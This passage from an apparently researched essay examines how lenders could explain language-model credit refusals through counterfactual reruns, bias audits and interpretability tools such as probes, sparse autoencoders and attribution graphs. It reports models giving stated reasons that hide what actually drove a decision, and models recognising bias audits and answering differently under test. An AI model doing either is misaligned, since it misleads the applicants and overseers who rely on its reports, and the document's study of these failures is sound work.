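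If the result for religion holds up, it could make some applicants less able to respond, because someone who receives fewer reasons has less to correct or contest. Telling the two models with the largest differences to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equal detail, did not significantly reduce the differences in style. The lender could avoid most of these differences by using fixed wording for each reason, as lenders already do with reason codes, but it would still have to choose the right reasons.

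### "Actually considered" and "actually applied"

Regulation B's commentary requires the reasons for a refusal to describe the factors "actually considered", and the EU's Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". A language model's explanation of its own decision could describe these correctly, but a lender that passes it on without checking has no good basis for believing that it does.

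A chain of thought is a stronger candidate for an explanation than an account written afterwards, because the model produced that text on the way to the verdict. A European lender could truthfully describe it as part of the procedure. Presenting the factors in the text as the principal reasons would go further. The commentary does not allow a lender to omit a principal reason, and the hint tests found omissions of this kind.

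The case is harder when a credit officer relies on the model's self-explanation. Suppose the illness led the model to recommend refusal, but its explanation mentions only "unstable employment", and the officer refuses the loan on that ground. A notice citing unstable employment would accurately report what the officer considered. If that were enough, a lender could make a false explanation lawful by having an employee believe it. This is a further argument for requiring the lender to disclose whatever affected the recommendation, not only what the officer read. In Europe, the officer's reasons would also not be enough if the recommendation itself counts as the decision under the SCHUFA ruling.

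### The comparison with human officers

One objection is that people also misreport their reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected them when asked. A credit officer may be just as unaware of why a letter made a bad impression. The law still accepts the officer's stated reasons without checking them against the officer's brain activity, so it may seem unfair to demand more from a language model.

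The objection shows that occasional errors alone can't disqualify an explanation. But the law accepts an officer's reasons only provisionally. A false reason violates Regulation B whoever wrote it, and an applicant who sues for discrimination can question the officer under oath and look for similar applicants whom the officer approved. Questioning a language model only produces more text whose accuracy is equally uncertain, and the model can't be punished for perjury.

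Lenders also have better ways to check a model than to check a person. They can rerun the model a hundred times on the same file without the paragraph about the illness and see whether the decision changes. A loan officer can't forget the file and judge it again. The law relies on officers' own accounts of their decisions partly because there is often no better evidence. A lender that can rerun its model has less excuse for relying on the explanation it generates.

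The comparison also leaves out that requiring reasons is partly meant to discourage discrimination. An officer who would have to write "illness" on a notice may hesitate to refuse on that ground. A model that can produce an acceptable reason for any verdict removes that restraint, and researchers have found hiring bias that does not appear in models' stated reasons. The lender can restore some of that restraint by changing the file to test whether each stated reason affects the verdict.

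## Testing what would have changed the decision

If a model refuses a loan and gives high card utilisation as the reason, the lender can lower the utilisation in the file and run the model again. The result can support a counterfactual explanation.

### The smallest change that reverses a refusal

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining automated decisions by stating what would have changed them. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. Such statements were meant to help people understand a decision, contest it or see what to change before applying again.

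Almost any refusal would become an approval if enough of the data were different, so the method looks for the altered record *x*′ that reaches the required score with the least change:

min over *x*′, max over λ of [ λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′) ]

Here *x* is the applicant's real record, *f*(*x*′) is the model's score for the altered one, and *y*′ is the score the applicant needs. The first term penalises records that miss that score, and *d* penalises records that are far from the original. The search raises the weight λ until the score is close enough to *y*′. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

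*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much item *k* typically varies between people. Suppose it is 20 points for utilisation and 24 months for time in the job. Cutting our applicant's utilisation from 82% to 50% then counts as 32/20 = 1.6, and having 38 months in the job instead of 14 counts as 24/24 = 1. If either change would secure the loan, the formula selects the longer time in the job, even though paying down the cards might be quicker than waiting two years.

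The explanation refers only to the data and the outcome, so nobody has to look inside the model to check it. Wachter and colleagues searched for explanations with an optimiser that uses a network's gradients, but a lender can also search by trial and error, using only the model's outputs.

### Rerunning the file

A letter has no obvious equivalent of *d*, and a language model can give different verdicts on the same file. The lender therefore has to choose the changes itself and compare approval rates.

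The lender should first keep the model version, prompt and settings constant. It then changes one fact everywhere it appears in the file. The 82% utilisation may also appear as a balance of 8,200 against a limit of 10,000, and the applicant's letter may mention cards that are nearly full. If the lender edits only the percentage, the file will be inconsistent, and the inconsistency may affect the model's output. Finally, the lender runs the original and altered files the same number of times, each time in a new session, and counts the approvals for each.

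Repeated runs are essential because a model's output can change even when the input doesn't. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) ran 572 CVs through several models seven times without changing anything. Shortlist membership changed by up to 18% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 30% with GPT-6 Luna. An employer who edited a CV and reran it once could easily mistake this variation for the effect of the edit. Some models vary less. In financial tasks at temperature zero, *LLM Output Drift* (2025) measured 100% consistency for two small models but 12.5% for the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

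Suppose our applicant is no longer borderline and the model usually refuses the original file. The lender tests two changes, running each version 20 times.

| Version of the file | Approvals in 20 runs | Approval rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 15% | 5–36% |
| Utilisation of 30% | 16 | 80% | 58–92% |
| Letter without the sentence on the work gap | 9 | 45% | 26–66% |

The intervals show which underlying approval rates are reasonably compatible with the counts. They come from Wilson's formula, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of runs and *z* = 1.96:

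[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The interval for lower utilisation is entirely above the interval for the original file. If utilisation made no difference, counts as far apart as 3 and 16 would occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such comparisons, so the lender can be confident of this effect.

It cannot say the same about the sentence on the work gap. Approvals tripled, but the intervals overlap between 26% and 36%. Overlap alone doesn't rule out an effect, so the counts should be compared directly. If the sentence had no effect, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 8% by Fisher's exact test. Some approximate tests give slightly under 5%, and the disagreement mostly shows that 20 runs are too few. If the same rates held over 100 runs each, the intervals would be about 9–23% and 36–55%, and the effect would be clear.

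Even with lower utilisation, the model refused the file four times, so the lender can say only that it would probably have approved the loan. The test also does not show whether 50% utilisation would have been low enough. The lender would need further runs at values between 30% and 82% to find out.

### Choosing changes that make sense

A lender could alter an applicant's file in endless ways to test what would have changed the decision. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) divides counterfactuals into necessary reasons, which are concise but may not exist, and sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be numerous. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, since the closest one may not be the most useful. Someone still has to choose which ones to give, and *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal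 Reasons* (2019) warns that this choice gives decision-makers unchecked power. For example, a lender could tell every applicant to reduce their card debt and leave out any counterfactual that would embarrass it.

Some changes are impossible. When Wachter and colleagues tried a simpler distance measure on law students' records, the search produced grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Limiting each item to a sensible range prevents this, but it doesn't account for changes that cause others. Our applicant might raise their income by moving to a better-paid job, which would reset their 14 months in the job to zero.

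Wachter and colleagues deliberately treat the items as independent, partly because people can use counterfactuals to check their data for errors. If a clerk typed 82% instead of 28%, correcting it would not change the other items. This reasoning suits an applicant who wants to find a mistake, but it is a poor defence when the applicant wants advice. Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations help to predict decisions, and avoided invented records by comparing real ones that differed in at most two items. Lenders could do this with past applications, though no two letters are likely to differ in only one fact.

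Deleting a sentence also changes the length and tone of a letter, and the model may react to those changes rather than to the missing fact. A lender should therefore test versions of the letter that keep every fact but change the wording. If rewording alone moved the approval rate from 15% to 40%, a rate of 45% without the sentence on the work gap would be weak evidence that the gap affected the decision. If the employment record still shows the gap, the test measures the effect of mentioning it in the letter, not the effect of having it.

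The result applies only to the model version that the lender tested. Our applicant might spend six months reducing their utilisation to 30% and then apply to a lender that has replaced its model.

### Asking the model to predict the change

Asking the model what would have changed its answer would take less work. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* with seven models that had to predict income, house prices or heart disease from two to four items of information. They ran each model on every possible combination of these items, so they knew exactly where its answers changed.

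When the researchers asked for a counterfactual, the models usually proposed one that worked but changed far more than necessary. To turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 in 46% of cases proposed the largest house the data allowed. This is like telling our applicant that the lender would have approved the loan if they had no debts and ten times the income. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models mostly proposed changes that were too small. In the income task, the average share of proposals that worked fell from 97% to 36%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the model checked for random variation, 91.4% of the failed proposals also failed under all 50 rewordings of the prompt, so random variation wasn't the main cause of its failures.

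Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, also found that models' predictions often disagreed with their own counterfactuals. Larger models seem to do better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten open models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own answers would change. The success rate rose 12 points with each doubling in model size. Asking a model to identify its reasons first brought its edits closer to human judgements of what mattered, but made them less likely to change its answer.

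Telling a model to ignore something it has read can move its answer further from the one it would have given without that information. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, using 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, including loan applications. Adding the person's race and gender moved GPT-4.1's log-odds of "yes" by 3.85 on average. When they asked the model to answer as if it did not know these details, its log-odds were 9.24 away from those it gave when the details were absent. They succeeded by giving the model the answer of a fresh copy that had seen only the redacted text.

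Training may improve a model's account of what would have changed its decision. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to predict their own behaviour on altered inputs, and found that the predictions could match the models' behaviour better than the answers used in training did. For now, the lender can sensibly use a model's suggestion to choose which change to test, but still has to run the test.

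### Changing the applicant's race or name

Researchers use the same procedure to look for discrimination. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real US mortgage applications and made six versions of each, one for every combination of two races and three credit scores. They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each of the 6,000 versions and at what interest rate. In further experiments, they replaced the stated race with a name or city associated with that race.

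| Signal of race | Approval rate for Black applicants | Interest rate for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 points lower | 0.35 points higher |
| Name | 1.3 points lower | 0.10 points higher |
| City | No significant difference | 0.06 points higher |

The gaps were larger for riskier applications. When applications stated the applicant's race, all eight models the researchers tested in April 2024 recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated the average approval gap and cut the interest rate gap to 0.14 points. But equal average approval rates don't mean that each applicant gets the decision they would have got if their race had not been stated. In Christian and Mazor's study, telling GPT-4.1 not to discriminate moved its answers further from the ones it gave without the information.

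Audits of newer models have mostly found much smaller gaps. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or white people. The model approved both groups at similar rates and with similar confidence. They compared the model's scores for approval and denial directly, so random sampling did not affect the decisions.

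Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant demographic difference after correction for the number of tests. However, the models often recognised the audit. When ranking four applications that differed only in name, they always declared a tie, and when asked what such a request was for, they usually called it a test of fairness or bias. The researchers also hid the comparison among applications of varying quality and still found no racial gap, though the lending test could have missed a small one. Being listed first gave an applicant an advantage about as large as any demographic difference they measured.

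Random variation can also look like bias. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) show in *AgentFairBench* that even if a model treats six groups alike, the gap between the highest and lowest scoring groups will on average be about 2.25 times the difference between two identical runs. In an earlier draft, they had interpreted a ratio of 2.4 as substantial disparity. After correcting for this, they found only a small effect in hiring, where names associated with white men scored lowest.

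The direction of bias can also change between versions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) audited 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to current ones, for racial bias in hiring, and only one favoured white-sounding names. Vohra and Ravikiran describe the result as a reversal between older and newer models. A lender therefore needs to repeat its audit whenever the model changes. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on mortgage processing and found systematic bias in whether they treated people with non-English names as foreign. An audit that compares only Black and white applicants would miss this, so a lender also needs to test more than two groups.

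### Counterfactuals as legal explanations

A tested counterfactual is close to the kind of explanation the EU's Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case. Our applicant could learn that the model approved their file in 3 of 20 runs, and in 16 of 20 when utilisation was changed to 30%. They could check the utilisation figure of 82% and, if it is right, argue that it should count for less. Like grouped attribution, though, a tested counterfactual describes how the model tends to treat the file and doesn't explain why a particular run ended in refusal.

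Counterfactuals are less suited to producing the list of principal reasons that US law requires. If either of two problems is enough for a refusal, correcting only one doesn't change the decision, so the lender has to test them together as well as separately. The size of an effect also depends on the size of the change. Cutting utilisation to 30% had more effect than deleting the sentence about the work gap, but cutting it to 75% might have had less. *The Hidden Assumptions* points out that such methods need some way to make different items comparable, and that looking only at how the items vary in the training data may not be adequate.

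A lender can still use reruns to check a list of reasons obtained by attribution or from the model itself. If changing a listed factor, alone or together with others, never affects the approval rate, the factor probably does not belong on the notice. This check does not find reasons missing from the list. If the lender never tries removing the illness from the letter, the notice can omit the reason that mattered most even though every reason on it passed the test.

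## Finding the concepts and computations behind an answer

Rerunning the model on an altered file shows which passages affect a decision, but not what the model inferred from them. Suppose approval becomes more likely when the lender deletes the paragraph about the illness. The model may have treated the illness as a threat to future income, or it may have classed the applicant as unreliable because the explanation read like an excuse. The lender can't test the second possibility by deleting the word "unreliable", because the letter never uses it.

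Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such an inference in the model's activations, then change the activations to see whether the answer changes. This requires either an open-weight model, whose developer has published the network's numbers, or the supplier's help.

### Probes

Probes classify a model's activations. To build one for "unreliable", the lender could collect 1,000 letters, ask people to mark those that portray the writer as unreliable, and run the language model on each. At a given layer and token, the activations form a list of several thousand numbers, *h*. The lender then fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

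*P*(unreliable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

agrees with people's marks as often as possible. This is the logistic regression of a simple credit scorer, with *w*·*h* as the weighted sum and activations in place of income and utilisation. If the probe also works on letters that the lender did not use to fit it, the activations contain information that separates the two groups.

An even simpler method is to average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction, a list of numbers showing how the activations typically differ between the groups. Tripathy and Buckmann did this for the Black- and white-associated names in their paired mortgage applications. The length of the difference grew from almost zero in the first layer of Gemma 3 12B to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. The model still approved both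 groups at almost the same rate.

A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model used the information. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) makes the same point about hiring, where a model may represent a candidate's demographic group without this affecting its recommendation. The probe may also have learned something other than its label, such as length if the letters marked "unreliable" happen to be shorter than the rest.

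### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a concept that somebody has thought to look for. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to find the concepts in a model's activations without a list of candidates. Many of the network's neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to read concepts from individual neurons. One explanation is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over many of them.

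A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list, *f*, in which most entries are zero:

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

*ĥ* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

Each entry of *f* is the strength of one internal feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second line rebuilds the activations approximately, by adding up one direction for each active internal feature in proportion to its strength. Training adjusts the weights *W* and constants *b* to minimise

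*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σᵢ |*f*ᵢ|

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second, called the L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the active internal features, so it favours using few of them. λ sets the balance between the two terms. If λ is zero, thousands of features can be active at once and none has to match a concept, but if it is very large, the few that remain rebuild the activations badly.

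Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues point out in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that the penalty has side effects. One is that training underestimates how strongly a feature is active. Suppose a single internal feature with a direction of length 1 is active, and its true strength is *a*. The loss for an estimated strength *f* is then (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest at *f* = *a* − λ/2. With *a* = 1 and λ = 0.2, training settles on 0.9.

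Researchers label an internal feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. They might label a feature "unreliable" if it responded to missed appointments, broken promises and late payments. The label is their judgment and may be wrong.

These internal features also may not be the ones the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the method on artificial data built from known features, and it recovered only 9% of them. The features of a real model aren't known in advance, so researchers mostly test whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task.

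The results of those tests have been disappointing. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. Sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes, which also needed little compute. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because of this result. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for spotting spurious correlations, such as a model's reliance on irrelevant formatting, but simpler methods did about as well. They also cite earlier successes, such as removing bias from a classifier, but note that each of those studies examined a single example.

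Tripathy and Buckmann had a similar failure with mortgages. They searched four layers for internal features that were more active for one racial group than the other, but none of the features they found was recognisably related to race. The information may have been spread across many features, or the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small. A lender that searched for "unreliable" in this way and found nothing could not rule out that the model had made that inference.

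### Attribution graphs

A list of active internal features doesn't show how they combined to produce an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for tracing the connections. In each layer of a language model, a block of neurons called a multi-layer perceptron processes the information that attention has gathered at each token. The Anthropic team trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to predict the output of these blocks using internal features instead of neurons. Its loss again combines an error term with a penalty for using many internal features. Replacing the original blocks with the transcoder gives what the team calls a replacement model.

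To study one prompt, the researchers keep the attention weights from the original model and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, so that the output matches exactly. The direct effect of an internal feature *s* on a later one *t* is then

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*(*s*→*t*)

where *a*ₛ is the strength of *s* and *w* is the weight of the connection on that prompt. The effects add up. If "illness" has a strength of 2 and a connection of 0.6 to "unreliable", it contributes 1.2. "Gap in work" might add 0.5 and "paid every bill" subtract 0.4, for a total of 1.3, and "unreliable" becomes active if that is above its threshold.

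The resulting network of effects is an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software removes the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group related internal features by hand.

### A medical example

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. In one of their examples, as in our applicant's case, the answer depends on a conclusion that appears nowhere in the prompt.

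The prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant. She has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model must name the one other symptom to ask about, and its most likely answers are visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt doesn't mention.

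The researchers found internal features for preeclampsia that were active anyway, including some that normally respond most strongly to the word itself. In the graph, the pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by the blood pressure and then the other symptoms. The preeclampsia features in turn activated features for visual problems and protein in the urine. A weaker set of features represented an alternative diagnosis, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts.

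These findings described the replacement model, so the team tested them on the original, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by suppressing the preeclampsia group. The features for the condition's symptoms became less active, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which is common in bile-duct and gallbladder disorders. This is fairly strong evidence that the model had inferred preeclampsia and that the inference affected its answer.

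Other medical examples were less clear. In one, the prompt described a man who was short of breath and had swollen ankles, and the model produced a question about chest pain. The graph linked that question to internal features for heart failure and acute coronary syndrome, but the symptoms in the prompt contributed only weakly to the coronary features. The researchers could not tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses.

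### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those examples the graphs captured only a small part of what the model computed.

The replacement model also leaves out some of the original model's computation. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder with 30 million internal features, and its normalised reconstruction error was still 21.7%. The missing computation appears in the graph as error nodes, which influence the answer but have no interpretation. In a test on a smaller research model, the researchers did not correct these errors, and the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They had excluded the easiest prompts from the test.

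The graphs also don't explain attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to an internal feature for text following "(b)", which doesn't help explain how the model selected 1945. The important step was in the attention weights, which the method takes as given. A lender's prompt that asks for "A" to approve and "B" to refuse has much the same form.

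An internal feature can also affect the answer by being inactive. Suppose the applicant's explanation would normally activate "temporary setback", which favours approval, but a sarcastic phrase in the letter suppresses it. The standard graph shows only active features, so it would leave out "temporary setback".

Finally, the replacement model can produce the right output through different computations than the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by removing one internal feature and measuring the effect on another. The graph's estimates of these effects had a reasonably good rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. But when they made the same change in both models, the differences between the models' responses grew considerably over later layers.

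This analysis gets harder as the input gets longer. The Haiku transcoder had an average of 235 active internal features per token, so a 600-token loan file would have about 141,000.

Researchers have since made the method easier to use. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software for open-weight models, and Neuronpedia, which hosts the interface, has published replications by researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the slow labelling and grouping of internal features, though so far only for one model and a limited set of tasks. The October edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a calculation that reads out concepts from a model's middle layers as tokens. In Anthropic's tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's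 reasoning more reliably than the original lens. Such a tool might produce a word like "unreliable" when applied to a model reading our applicant's file, even if nobody had trained a probe for it.

However, researchers have become less ambitious about explaining whole models. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from reverse-engineering networks to solving specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has also shifted towards work with nearer-term uses. A lender needs an account that works for the particular applicant it has refused, even if that account doesn't cover the whole network.

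### Interventions

Researchers can change a model's activations in several ways while it runs. Let *u* be a vector of length 1 that corresponds to a concept, and let *h*·*u* be the amount of that concept in the activations *h*.

| Intervention | New activations | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | *h* + α*u* | Adds an amount α of the concept, or subtracts it if α is negative |
| Removal | *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u* | Sets the amount to zero |
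| Neutralising | *h* − (*h*·*u* − *m*)*u* | Sets the amount to a chosen neutral value *m* |

The neutral value along a direction is not always zero. Suppose activations along a gender direction average 4 for men and 2 for women. Setting everyone to the midpoint, 3, removes the difference and stays within the normal range, while setting everyone to 0 removes it but produces activations unlike those of any real candidate.

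Researchers can also replace one concept with another. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the internal features for Texas and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Replacement is more convincing evidence than suppression alone, because damaging a network can produce many wrong answers but is unlikely to produce the predicted one.

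An internal feature that is active on the right texts may still have little effect when researchers amplify it. The May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether it will change the model's behaviour.

### Race and gender in hiring decisions

The study closest to a legally significant decision is *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Karvonen and Marks changed the names and pronouns on real résumés from IT workers to signal a Black or white, male or female candidate, then had language models decide whether to invite each candidate to an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fairness.

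With simple prompts, the instructions worked, and the four open-weight models had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always favouring Black candidates over white candidates and women over men. The racial gap for one open-weight model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11.

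Commercial models behaved similarly. When the prompt included Meta's company description and asked for only a yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6–9 points. Asking the models to reason first removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the models to be highly selective. The researchers suspected that the passages about diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but deleting those passages left the gaps about the same size.

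Karvonen and Marks searched the models' stated reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case in which race or gender was given as a justification. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's demographic details, and found no acknowledgment of those details in its reasoning. In one pair of otherwise identical résumés, the stated reason for accepting "Tamika Williams" was that skills from a mostly military career would transfer to the company. The stated reasons for rejecting "Todd Baker" included his mostly military experience.

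The researchers then neutralised race and gender inside the four open-weight models. They found a direction for each by comparing average activations on a separate set of short, artificial scenarios. As the models processed the résumés, the researchers set the activations along both directions to the midpoint between the groups, at every token and layer. The remaining gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5.

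The intervention also worked when the résumé gave no name and mentioned only membership of a college's alumni network. Some models had favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college can also signal prestige or region, but the researchers had derived the race direction without any information about colleges, so the intervention's success suggests that race was at least part of the explanation.

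The intervention also had side effects. Setting the amounts to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, and even the gentler version lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, Gemma 3 12B's overall acceptance rate rose 13.5 points, from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but the intervention must have changed something else that made this model more willing to accept people. If two equally large groups start 12 points apart and both end up at the higher group's rate, the average rises by only 6 points.

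For someone seeking an explanation, this matters more than the small loss in test scores. The experiment is good evidence that race and gender affected decisions, because the gap appeared when only the demographic signals differed and nearly vanished when the researchers neutralised those directions. It is weaker evidence about any one candidate, because a rejection that becomes an acceptance after the intervention might reflect the general rise in acceptances.

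The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to search for internal features related to demographics, hoping to predict which models would become biased. They saw a suggestive correlation, but they drew no firm conclusion because they had tested few models and could have analysed the data in many ways.

### Later work on credit and scoring

Tripathy and Buckmann studied the same kind of question in mortgage decisions, using a model that already approved applicants from both groups at similar rates. They added their race direction to Gemma 3's activations for 32 applicants with white-associated names whom it had approved. Adding 40 times the average difference between the groups in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Shifting the activations the other way for refused applicants with Black-associated names produced few approvals. Directions based on names from the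 same racial group had much less effect, so the result doesn't come merely from changing a name.

They conclude that a model can pass an audit of its decisions and still contain biased information capable of changing them. That is a reasonable warning for anyone who plans to modify the model or its prompt. But changing a real applicant's name moves the activations by about the average difference, not 40 times that, and at the average difference the approval rates were almost equal. The experiment shows that race could affect a decision if somebody amplified the signal, but not that it affected the decision for any of these applicants. The pattern also depended on the model. In Qwen2.5-14B, the intervention worked best on applicants with Black-associated names.

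*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) studied language models that score other texts, and used the models' internal directions to detect and control biased scoring. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) examined race and ethnicity cues and found neurons that were consistently active and influential on text from a specialised field. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* sketches a tool for checking individual hiring decisions, but describes it as speculative. This "Causal Auditor" would compare a model's internal pathways for two résumés that differ only in a suspected proxy, such as the name of a university.

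### Testing for "unreliable" in the applicant's file

To show that the model inferred "unreliable" from our applicant's letter and acted on it, the lender would need evidence for both steps. It would first have to find a probe or internal feature that distinguishes letters portraying an unreliable writer from other letters, including letters the lender didn't use to find it. The probe or feature would have to respond to the applicant's third paragraph, and respond less when the lender removes the passage about the illness. The lender would then have to strengthen or weaken the corresponding signal inside the model and check whether the verdict changes.

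If the model answers in one word, the lender can read the probability of approval directly. The lender can hold the concept "unreliable" at its average level in letters from approved applicants to keep the activations realistic.

| File | Activations | Probability of approval | Log-odds of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | 15% | −1.73 |
| Third paragraph removed | Unchanged | 60% | 0.41 |
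| Original | "Unreliable" held at the average | 50% | 0.00 |
| Third paragraph removed | "Unreliable" held at the average | 62% | 0.49 |
| Original | Unrelated internal feature changed by the same amount | 16% | −1.66 |

Removing the paragraph normally raises the log-odds by 2.14, but by only 0.49 when "unreliable" is held constant. About 77% of the paragraph's effect (1 − 0.49/2.14) therefore depends on "unreliable". The last row suggests that an arbitrary disturbance of this size would be unlikely to do the same.

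The lender should also run the test in reverse. It could take a similar file that the model approves, raise "unreliable" to the level in our applicant's file, and check whether approval becomes less likely. It should also take files refused for other reasons, such as a recent bankruptcy, and hold "unreliable" at its average level. If approvals rise there too, the lender may have found an internal feature that only promotes the word "refuse", and suppressing it would reverse almost any refusal without revealing the reason.

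The label given to an internal feature also needs testing, because a feature called "unreliable" might respond to illness or to apologetic language instead. The lender could write test letters from people who were ill but paid every bill on time, and from healthy people who repeatedly missed payments. If only the letters about illness activate the feature, the label is wrong, and the model was responding to illness, which the lender may have no right to consider.

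If the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, the lender has to keep the internal feature suppressed while the model generates that text. Otherwise the reasoning could include a sentence calling the applicant unreliable, which could affect the verdict even if the lender suppresses the feature afterward. If the reasoning is sampled, the lender would again need to run the model repeatedly to estimate the probability of approval.

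The test might also find that suppressing the internal feature the lender labelled "unreliable" has no effect, even if the refusal depended on the inference. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms operating in parallel on almost every prompt they investigated, and suppressing one can leave another to produce the same answer. The model might represent "unreliable" through hundreds of weak internal features, or the lender might have chosen the wrong layer.

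## Turning internal evidence into a statement of reasons

Suppose the lender has run those tests and found that most of the effect of our applicant's third paragraph depends on the signal the lender labelled "unreliable". The lender now has a direction in the model's activations, a label and some probabilities, but the applicant needs a reason they can understand. An activation-to-text tool, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language, might help the lender write one. It might also suggest "unreliable" even if nobody had thought to look for it.

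### Asking questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of four language models to answer questions about the originals' activations. They used roughly one million training examples of three kinds. In the first, the original model had instructions for a conversation, such as to talk like a pirate, and the copy had to answer questions about those instructions. In the second, the copy had to answer a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the third, it had to write up to 20 of the tokens just before or after a passage. The researchers had the text behind every activation, so they always knew the right answer.

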